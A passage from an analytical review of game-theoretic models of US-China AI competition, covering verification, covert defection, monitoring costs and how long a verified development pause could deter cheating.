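|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
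| The country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5 instead of 6. When *c* is 3, each country does best by copying its rival. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Verification matters even in the second case, where neither country wants to cheat a careful rival. Let *G* stand for (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), the value of a head start, which is 2 here. By being careful rather than accelerating, a country gains *c* − *G* if its rival is careful too, but loses *G* if the rival accelerates. So restraint is the better choice only if the country puts the chance of a careful rival above *G*/*c*. That threshold is two in three when *c* is 3, and falls to one in five when *c* is 10.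 Inspections could provide the missing confidence without threats, and they would need to provide less evidence when the shared risk is more frightening.

### When the race lasts many rounds

Governments revise their AI policies, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let *n* be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. In each round without AGI, ordinary progress in AI still earns each country *C* if both are careful and *D* if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. Both countries follow grim trigger, so once either accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

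On average, *n*/(1 − *n*) rounds pass before AGI arrives. Permanent restraint is therefore worth

0.5A + 0.5B + [*n*/(1 − *n*)]*C*.

A country that breaks the restraint has one round to itself before its rival follows. Its total is

0.5A + 0.5B − *c* + [*n*/(1 − *n*)]*D* + (1 − *n*)*G* + *n*(*F* − *D*).

Restraint is the better choice when the first amount exceeds the second, which simplifies to

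*c* + [*n*/(1 − *n*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *n*)*G* + *n*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is the country's loss from breaking the restraint, which adds the risk of catastrophe and gives up the better income of a careful world. The right side is its gain from its one round alone, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in that round and some extra income if it does not. If AGI is certain to arrive in the first round, *n* is 0 and the condition becomes *c* > *G*, as in the game played once.

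The table uses invented incomes to show how much the threat of retaliation helps sustain restraint. It gives the smallest catastrophe cost *c* at which restraint holds when *C* is 1, *D* is 0.8, *F* is 1.2 and *G* is still 2. In the middle column, each country picks a pace once and keeps it until AGI arrives, so no country can retaliate.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round | *c* needed without retaliation | *c* needed with permanent retaliation |
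|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.80 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.05 | 1.63 |

When AGI is probably many rounds away, the threat of retaliation can restrain two countries even if neither fears catastrophe. The threat has less effect as AGI gets closer. When AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in any given round, the threat lowers the *c* needed for restraint only from 2.05 to 1.63, so most of the restraint has to come from fear of catastrophe.

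This result depends on *C* being larger than *D*, which would be true if haste wasted money or caused accidents that put customers off. But if both countries earned more from faster progress than from careful progress, a long wait for AGI would work against restraint, because each would profit more from mutual racing than from the agreement. Abraham and colleagues show that when AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any one round, the outcome depends almost entirely on which of the two incomes is larger. The model does not determine which one is.

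In a third RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a single encounter between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country chooses to sabotage the other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse in his account, as do new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control of AI. Abraham and colleagues disagree with Root about whether a long contest helps cooperation, but in both accounts a large enough shared danger does.

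Grim trigger also requires each country to see what the other has done. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, a country that accelerates faces retaliation in the next round. They acknowledge that punishment can work only if countries can detect when their rivals are not cooperating, but their equations include no chance that acceleration goes undetected.

### Cheating in secret

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, drops the assumption that rivals can see each other's pace. In its two-stage game, each state first decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry beyond what its domestic policy requires. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply with an understanding of restraint, race openly, or defect covertly by breaking the understanding while appearing to keep it.

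Sytsma and Moon find that fear of catastrophe deters some covert defection but not all. A state that secretly cuts corners on safety may cause a disaster that it will suffer too, so it has a reason to stop even if nobody is watching. But a state that cheats to reach AGI first may think the prize is worth the risk, so only detection followed by punishment can deter it.

Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of rivals agreeing to restrain themselves because they recognised a shared danger. But the convention had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly two decades. Fear of epidemics led the Soviet government to sign but did not make it comply.

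### How good detection has to be

A simple calculation, which is illustrative and not Sytsma and Moon's own model, shows how likely detection must be for the threat of renewed racing to deter cheating. It uses the payoffs from the first prisoner's dilemma in this account, which are 5 for cheating alone (T), 3 for mutual restraint (R) and 1 for mutual cheating (P). The chance that the rival detects a covert breach in the same round is *p*. Effective patience, β, is a player's ordinary patience multiplied by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived by the next round. A state with patience of 0.95 that sees a 5% chance of AGI arriving each round has a β of about 0.9. If that estimate rises to 37%, its β falls to about 0.6.

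A cheater gains T − R at once. If the rival notices, both sides get P instead of R in every later round, and that loss is worth β(R − P)/(1 − β) to the cheater today. Since the rival notices only with probability *p*, the threat deters covert cheating if

T − R ≤ *p*β(R − P)/(1 − β).

With these payoffs, *p* must be at least (1 − β)/β, whether a state plans to cheat once or to keep cheating until it is caught.

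The table adds two variations. In the third column, a state that cheats alone also takes an expected loss of 1 from the risk of catastrophe. The last column omits that loss, but monitors wrongly accuse a compliant state in 5% of rounds, and a false accusation ends restraint just as a true one would.

| Effective patience β | Detection chance needed | Needed if the cheater also fears catastrophe | Needed with 5% false alarms |
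|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | impossible |
| 0.4 | impossible | 0.75 | impossible |

Poor monitoring can still deter cheating if the parties give enough weight to the future. At a β of 0.9, inspectors need to catch only one breach in nine in any one round, because a cheater stands to lose the benefits of many future rounds of restraint. At 0.6, they must catch two in three. Below 0.5, even perfect inspectors cannot deter cheating, because the cheater values the immediate gain more than those future benefits. Sytsma and Moon likewise find that verification becomes less effective as AGI appears imminent, since less time remains to punish cheaters.

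Fear of catastrophe halves the chance of detection needed for the threat to work, and it can restrain a state that would otherwise be too impatient. If the expected loss rose from 1 to 2, cheating would gain nothing and no detection would be needed. False alarms nearly double the chance of detection needed at a β of 0.9, because honesty no longer guarantees good treatment and because an agreement that may collapse by mistake is worth less to keep. Inspectors who find more breaches by accusing more readily may therefore weaken deterrence.

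The example assumes a low payoff for successful cheating, with T at only 5. If a secret lead brought a good chance of building AGI first, T might be 10. The detection chance needed at a β of 0.9 would then rise from 0.11 to 0.39, and at 0.6 no level of detection would be enough. A government designing an inspection system would have to guess how much its rival values building AGI first. If it guessed too low, its inspectors would catch some cheating but wouldn't deter it.

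### Why verification begins at home

A government cannot show a foreign rival what it does not know itself. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the computing power used to train any model, and China asks for evidence of American compliance. If the American government keeps no record of who owns large stocks of AI chips or what they run on them, it can only pass on the companies' assurances. A company might be exceeding the limit without the government's knowledge. Even if every company is complying, an honest government would have no more evidence to offer China than a dishonest one.

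Sytsma and Moon conclude that without domestic oversight, rivals cannot credibly commit to restraint even when both want it. They recommend that governments treat computing power registers, developer licences, data centre audits and incident reporting as part of national security, because these create the evidence that any international agreement would depend on. An official who argues for a chip register usually has to justify it by its domestic benefits. On this account, the register also gives the country the option of making a credible international agreement, which it would otherwise lack. If the government waited until it wanted an agreement, it would still need time to build the register.

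A rival needs more than domestic oversight. Such oversight lets a government see what its companies are doing, but the government itself may be cheating. It could keep an accurate register of commercial data centres and leave out a military one. The rival therefore needs access to the records and an independent way to find what they omit. But a register of data centres can also be used as a list of targets, so a state that expects sabotage, as under MAIM, has reason to keep it secret. An agreement might have to include a promise not to attack the sites it reveals. Sytsma and Moon also suggest investing in ways to prove compliance without exposing sensitive information, which would make openness less risky.

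Cost matters because restraint is feasible only if the state that finds transparency more expensive is willing to accept it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 3 a round to each state and racing 1, and that restraint is possible only if both have overseen their industries. Oversight costs the first state 0.5 a round and the second 2.5. The second would end up with 0.5 under restraint, which is less than it gets by racing, so it refuses, and restraint fails even though the first state is willing. But if the first state pays 1 of its rival's costs, each is left with 1.5 a round, which is more than it gets by racing. Sytsma and Moon recommend technical assistance and shared monitoring platforms for this reason. A state that helps its rival inspect its own industry also benefits, because the help makes possible a restraint that the state could not have achieved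 by improving its own inspections.

Restraint can fail even when both states would be better off with oversight. If oversight lowers each state's payoff by 0.5, a state that adopts it gains 1.5 overall when its rival does too, and loses 0.5 when the rival does not. It should adopt oversight if it thinks the rival is at least 25% likely to do the same. If oversight lowers the payoff by 1.5, that threshold rises to 75%. Sytsma and Moon call this a trap, in which each state stays opaque because it doubts that the other will open up, although both would prefer restraint. Escaping the trap may be easier than escaping the race itself, because passing a licensing law or publishing a register is visible. One government can take that step first, at a limited loss, and see whether the other follows.

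### Whether restraint is rational for each state

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (*Just Security*, 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a single encounter, that can be true only if R is greater than T, so that a state facing a careful rival does better by being careful too. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, the danger *c* has to exceed the head start *G*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same ordering, setting mutual restraint at 5 and racing alone at 3.

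If T is greater than R, the claim can hold only over many rounds, and only if the states are patient enough and likely enough to detect cheating.

The two cases call for different kinds of verification. If R is greater, each state mainly needs reassurance that the other sees the danger as it does, and fairly loose checks may be enough. If T is greater, the checks have to catch a state that is determined to cheat and has planned around them. It is also not enough to show that restraint would be rational given the true size of the danger, because governments act on what they believe. Two governments that both underestimated *c* would race each other into a disaster that either would have made concessions to avoid.

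American officials speak as if the lead were worth a great deal. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, describes his country's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. One would expect this from a state that thinks T is greater than R, though it doesn't show how the government would choose if it could be sure of Chinese restraint. Negotiators who assumed that T was no greater than R would probably ask for too little inspection.

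### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments opened a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November they confirmed that the next round would be on the 27th.

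None of the terms the two governments had announced by then provided for verification. The terms covered discussion and warnings, and neither government had agreed to limit the pace of its AI development, so an inspector would have had no limit to check. Bessent's plans for the dialogue were also modest. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

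The incident channel relies on each government to report on itself. A government has reason to warn its rival about a runaway system that threatens both, but not to reveal that it is cheating. The channel might still reduce false alarms by giving an accused state a quick way to explain a suspicious event. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, so it is hard to judge how well this would work.

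Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be difficult to check in any case, since a rival would have to know who or what gave an order inside a foreign military headquarters.

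An unverified understanding can be worth having if both sides would do the same thing without it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that before the two countries' leaders made an earlier statement on AI restraint, each side already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and the negotiators settled only when and how to announce it. Brookings suggests this as a possible model for the new dialogue. The model suits dangers that a state fears bringing on itself, such as a machine starting a war by mistake, but not a promise to slow down, which each side would be tempted to break if the other kept it.

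Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such rules can slow a rival without its consent or inspections. They also give the rival a reason to hide where it gets its computing power, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

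Gilad Abiri, in a commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If each government imposed such requirements at home, it would have to collect evidence about its own developers, as Sytsma and Moon recommend. The governments would still have to agree on what to limit and how much of that evidence to show each other.

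## How long a verified agreement can deter cheating

Outside researchers have already proposed limits on AI development that inspectors could check. One proposal is Plan A, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project present in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, lets inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, and makes its research public. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to take perhaps a decade over development that might otherwise take a single year.

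Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, examines in *Agreements Have a Clock* whether inspection could deter cheating throughout a five-year pause. Gan finds that deterrence weakens during a pause even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips. AI does not advance in this model, whereas in Sytsma and Moon's game of covert defection, deterrence weakened because AGI was getting closer.

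### Why a paused leader stays ahead for a while

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. If *F*<sub>A</sub> is the leader's capability and *F*<sub>B</sub> the follower's, the follower's progress per month is

*a* e<sup>γ*t*</sup> ρ(*F*<sub>B</sub>) + *k*(*F*<sub>A</sub> − *F*<sub>B</sub>).

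The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a*, grows at rate γ as the country gains computing power, and is multiplied by ρ, which rises with capability because better AI speeds up research. The part after the plus sign is diffusion, which closes a fixed share *k* of the remaining gap each month and stops when the follower catches up.

Suppose the follower is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion. The leader's raw lead is six months, because at that speed the follower would need six months to reach the leader's present position. But if the leader halts, the follower slows down as it approaches, since it has less left to copy. With 30 points to go, diffusion brings only 4 points a month, and with 15 to go it brings 2. If own research stays at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

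ln(1 + *u*) / *k*,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Here *u* is 4 and *k* is 8/60, so catching up takes about 12 months, twice the raw lead.

Gan's follower is also six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Both figures follow AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. To fit both figures, Gan has to attribute 81% of the follower's initial progress to diffusion, a share that nobody has measured directly.

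### Why the time runs down

In a pause that both countries respect, the gap between their best models stays at 60 points, so comparing those models would reveal no change. But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year, even if unused. In the example, a follower that starts to cheat one year into the pause gains 4 points a month from its own research at first, instead of 2, and catches up in about 8 months. If it waits two years, it starts at 8 points a month and needs about 5 months. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up during the catch-up, the times are 8.61 and 5.74 months.

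The catch-up time limits the response window, which is the time in which a country can still undo a secret advance by responding. Gan counts the window from the day the cheating starts, so slow detection leaves less time to respond. Gan also subtracts any time the victim needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, restarting takes no time, so the window equals the catch-up time.

### What inspectors must achieve and what governments will pay

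Gan's game covers one round of decisions at a review date. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If inspectors find a secret advance within the detection window, the other country can restart development, which turns the cheater's head start into an ordinary race. If they don't find it in time, the cheater keeps its advantage, and nobody can punish it afterwards.

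Gan assigns a payoff of 3.2 to cheating alone (T), 2.5 to mutual restraint (R), 1.0 to mutual racing (P) and 0.6 to waiting while the rival advances (S). The letters are those used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma and differ from Gan's. A country values its survival at 1 and full control of the future at 4, and expects to get half of that control under either mutual restraint or a race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% under mutual restraint, 20% if one country advances and 40% if both do. Under mutual restraint, pausing lowers the payoff by 0.2, so R is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2. Because P is larger than S, a country that discovers cheating does better by restarting than by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible.

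Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would find a secret advance, in findings per month, and *w* the response window. The chance that they find nothing in time is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. The cheater then gets T, and otherwise it gets P, so cheating does not pay if

e<sup>−*mw*</sup>(T − P) ≤ R − P.

Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

*m* ≥ ln[(T − P) / (R − P)] / *w*.

With Gan's payoffs the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring, in exact proportion.

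Governments will not pay any price for this. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, it joins the agreement only if R − η*m* is at least P, the value of racing. The most monitoring it will accept is therefore

*m* ≤ (R − P) / η.

Gan sets η at 27, which makes this limit about 0.056 findings per month. The limit does not depend on the window, whereas the monitoring needed for deterrence rises as the window shrinks, so the two must eventually meet. They do so at

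*w* = η × ln[(T − P) / (R − P)] / (R − P) = 27 × 0.383 / 1.5 = 6.89 months.

Below this critical window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost the countries paying for it more than the agreement is worth to them.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Longest average time inspectors can take to find cheating (months) | Cost of that monitoring to each country | Will both pay? (The agreement is worth 1.5) |
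|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 1.80 | No |

Inspectors who take 31 months on average to find cheating can still deter a country that needs only 12 months to catch up. They have a 32% chance of finding the cheating in time, which is just enough to make it not worth the risk. Cutting a cheater's chance of success from 68% to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, and the burden on each country would be about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. The agreement therefore offers little protection against a government that values a secret lead more than its rivals suppose.

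### How far the date can move

In the main example, the follower's window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. Gan also calculates how that date changes under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
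| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

When monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin, because the follower's window is only 12 months at the start. When monitoring costs half as much, the agreement does not really fail at month 31.8. The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

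Under matched safety research, both countries promise to do equal work on making AI safe, and inspectors check this along with the pause. This makes mutual restraint less dangerous, though it does not slow a cheater down. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% chance of catastrophe raises R, the payoff from mutual restraint, from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring. The agreement therefore lasts longer, unless checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

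### Why near-equal rivals have less time

In the main example, copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Copying slows down as the follower approaches the leader, but the follower's own research does not, so a follower that relies less on copying closes the same gap sooner. If copying supplies 41% of initial progress, a follower that starts six months behind, as in the main example, catches up in 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which neither country would pay for unless monitoring became much cheaper.

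Between countries with equally capable AI, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring is enough, so an agreement is possible only if a cheater needs a substantial lead before it can use it. If that lead must equal the progress a country would have made in the first 12 months at full speed without a pause, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If six months of such progress is enough, the agreement can never start.

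This differs from the game between political parties, in which equal powers made restraint easier. There, the injured party could wait for its next turn in office, so restraint depended on how hard it could retaliate. In Gan's model the victim has to act before the cheater gets out of reach, and a lead provides time to act. Equality still helps in one way, by increasing what the follower gains from restraint. If the follower expects only 45% of control in a race instead of half, the last date falls from month 18.9 to 10.8.

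### What the dates rest on

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The dates are sensitive to these payoffs. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of AI progress puts the chance at 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and monitoring cannot deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe helped to restrain cheaters in RAND's models, but in Gan's game it can also restrain the country that is supposed to respond.

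A milder scenario doesn't necessarily help. If racing carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, and at the baseline cost the agreement lasts only a few days.

The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. In Gan's main example, monitoring takes up more than half of what each country gains from the agreement on the first day. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, give a much smaller estimate of a few billion dollars for the initial hardware and perhaps 0.1–1% added to the price of each new data centre. If that were enough to detect cheating reliably, governments could afford far more monitoring than Gan's example allows. But a proponent's estimate of equipment prices does not show how quickly the equipment would expose a determined cheater. Neither figure includes the security a country loses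 by letting inspectors in.

Gan's game may make cheating look too attractive because it treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In the simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and goes undetected, the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore worth the risk only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance in a military confrontation. However, Gan simply assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may end at month 12.4.

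AI Futures Project offered the scenario's figures for the risks and the speed of progress "for the sake of example", and stressed how uncertain it was. A test of Plan A that uses the plan's own numbers is also not fully independent. The game leaves out false alarms, which would make deterrence harder, and repeated renewals of the agreement, which might make it easier.

All the dates come from one working paper that nobody has yet replicated. Gan used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all the output. Readers can verify the two limits on monitoring by hand from the steps above. The catch-up times depend on the code, although the simple 60-point example gives results within about half a month of them.

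The qualitative result is much more robust than the dates. For any reasonable choice of numbers, if computing power keeps growing while AI capabilities stand still, a country that starts cheating later will catch up faster, and its rival will have less time to respond. When Gan doubles the time that unrestrained AI development would take, the last date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The conclusion that the agreement must therefore end is less certain, because it depends on the cost of monitoring and the value of restraint staying fixed. In the main example, reducing the cost of monitoring by about a sixth would be enough to keep the agreement in force at month 24.

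### Plan A's five-year pause

Month 18.9 would fall in the second year of Plan A's five-year pause, but Gan's pause starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's starts later, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Computing power also grows much more slowly in Plan A than in Gan's example, where it quadruples every year. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites a supplement to Plan A in which it grows by roughly 26% to 100% a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. Gan's agreement fails once computing power has grown about ninefold, which would take a little over three years at the fastest of Plan A's rates and more than nine at the slowest. This rough conversion leaves everything else in Gan's example unchanged, but it suggests that slower chip production could make the agreement last for the whole pause.

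However, Plan A's pause would begin with a huge stock of chips. Forethought, a research organisation, calculates that computing power grows a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, while the deal holds back improvements in software. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might take about two weeks. Rivals would have only days to respond, and a monthly inspection could come too late.

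Plan A would also narrow the United States' lead over China. Forethought reports that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China before the deal, but less than twice as much by 2040. China also catches up on methods, because all research is public. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's computing power and no help from diffusion must be at least 7.3 months behind for an agreement to start. With access to all American research, China would probably be less than 7.3 months behind. The terms that make Plan A attractive to China and easier to verify therefore leave the United States less time to respond if China cheats.

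How much an agreement's length matters also depends on the cheater's resources. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, AI Futures Project expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A five-year pause looks safe against such a project. Gan's cheater is more dangerous because it uses its whole research programme. To do that under Plan A, it would have to deceive the auditors inside its own data centres.

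AI Futures Project anticipated the problem of accumulated chips and proposed a harsher punishment than a renewed race. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each country keeps nearly all its data centres where the other can destroy them, and each destroys the other's if it detects cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own, and the Americans might already have copied their best model to safety. In Gan's game, by contrast, restarting the race usually benefits the victim, but it only works while the victim still has time to catch up with the cheater.

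Forethought leans towards a different kind of pause, which stops the growth of computing power but lets software improve slowly under supervision. In Gan's model, this would keep deterrence from weakening over time, because a cheater would gain nothing by waiting. But improved software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought also thinks that running larger models is probably safer than inventing new methods as a way to make AI more capable, since developers can keep a large model's reasoning readable.

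Gan suggests that a long agreement could instead tighten its detection standard over time or let development restart earlier. An early restart removes the temptation to cheat if it comes before a cheater could catch up, but the countries may not yet know how to continue safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes holding back superintelligence until developers can build it safely, with no fixed limit on how long deterrence must last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it is still unclear under what conditions such limits should be relaxed. Negotiators who tie the end of a pause to progress in safety research would also have to limit chip production or find ways to catch cheating faster each year.

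## Whether hidden capability can be detected in time

Inspectors can catch cheating faster only if a secret advance leaves signs that outsiders can recognise. In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that rivals cannot count on such signs. He was criticising MAIM, under which the United States and China must each judge from outside how close the other is to superintelligence. He expected them to judge badly because chips and data centres are poor guides to how good a country's AI is, progress may come in bursts that intelligence agencies cannot follow, and developers spread their work over many laboratories and sites. He also shared the worry that spies sent to watch a rival would steal from it.

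### What rivals can see

Satellites can photograph large data centres, and chip sales leave records. Daley adds in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that once a site is known, an agreement could require the owner to produce logs of how it has used the machines.

An observer can estimate how much computing a country can do from its buildings and chips, but they reveal much less about what that computing achieves. If a rival's stock of chips doubles in a year while better training methods let each chip do three times as much useful work, the real gain is sixfold, but an observer who counts chips sees only a doubling. Arnold therefore wants governments to also track new algorithms, new model designs, more efficient use of data, and the movements of skilled people. Algorithms are harder to detect than chips, though, because an algorithm can fit on a few pages and needs no new building.

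His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, which its developers partly credited to better algorithms. Senior policymakers from two American administrations said they were surprised. The episode only partly supports Arnold's point about chips. DeepSeek published its model, so the surprise was brief, and R1 brought China closer to the American frontier without putting it ahead.

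Internal use is also hard to see. A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or running AI research. Unreleased models are even harder to detect, unless the developer reveals them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing hundreds of manuscripts by a model it had not released. Mathematicians could then judge the model's abilities from the results, but OpenAI had chosen what they would see and when.

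Arnold thinks China can monitor American AI development more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese firms publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but their laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. If he is right, the threat of sabotage or retaliation should deter American developers more reliably than Chinese ones, and the United States is more likely than China to raise a false alarm.

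### False alarms and missed advances

In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly concludes that China is racing ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and their government does nothing until it is too late. Like a dictator's allies, monitors can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

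Suppose a rival makes a secret dash for superintelligence in one year out of twenty, and an intelligence agency notices 80% of these dashes but also raises the alarm in 10% of quiet years. Over a century, it would raise about four true alarms and nine or ten false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms would be true. A stricter agency might raise the alarm in just 2% of quiet years but catch only half of the dashes. About 57% of its alarms would be true.

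A frightened government will probably prefer the first agency. If it thinks domination by the rival would be five times as bad as an attack that stopped the dash, it will see attacking as the better choice whenever an alarm is more than 20% likely to be right. It would then attack even if it knew that most such alarms were false. Arnold, like Mazarr, fears that mutual suspicion would give each side a reason to strike first.

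The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro build a theory of war on this kind of uncertainty in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their theory, the shift in power, which Fearon and Powell take as given, depends on whether a state chooses to arm, and its opponent sees that choice only imperfectly.

A small game with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. A state gives up 5 points to arm and gains 10 if nobody attacks. Its opponent loses 30 points if the state arms without being attacked. An attack always stops the arming, but the opponent loses 10 points by attacking. If the opponent can see everything, it will attack whenever the state arms. The state knows this and doesn't arm, so there is no war.

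At the other extreme, the opponent cannot see whether the state is arming. If the opponent never attacked, the state would arm, but if it always attacked, the state would gain nothing by arming and there would be no reason to attack. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random. The state arms one time in three, which leaves its opponent indifferent between waiting and attacking. The opponent attacks half the time, so the state does equally well whether or not it arms. Two out of three attacks therefore hit a state that was not arming. Real intelligence lies between these extremes, but secrecy produces both the hidden arming and the mistaken wars. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which searchers found no stocks of the weapons that the invasion was meant to remove.

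### Why inspections that reassure also expose

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why a state with no violations to hide often still refuses inspections. Inspectors need enough access to judge whether a state is complying, but as Daley summarises the argument, that access can also reveal weaknesses for an adversary to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if the least access that would reassure one side is no more than the most that the other can safely allow. Otherwise, both may prefer an arms race that leaves them worse off.

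In the 1990s the United States used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. His government therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had little left to hide, and outsiders could easily take the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

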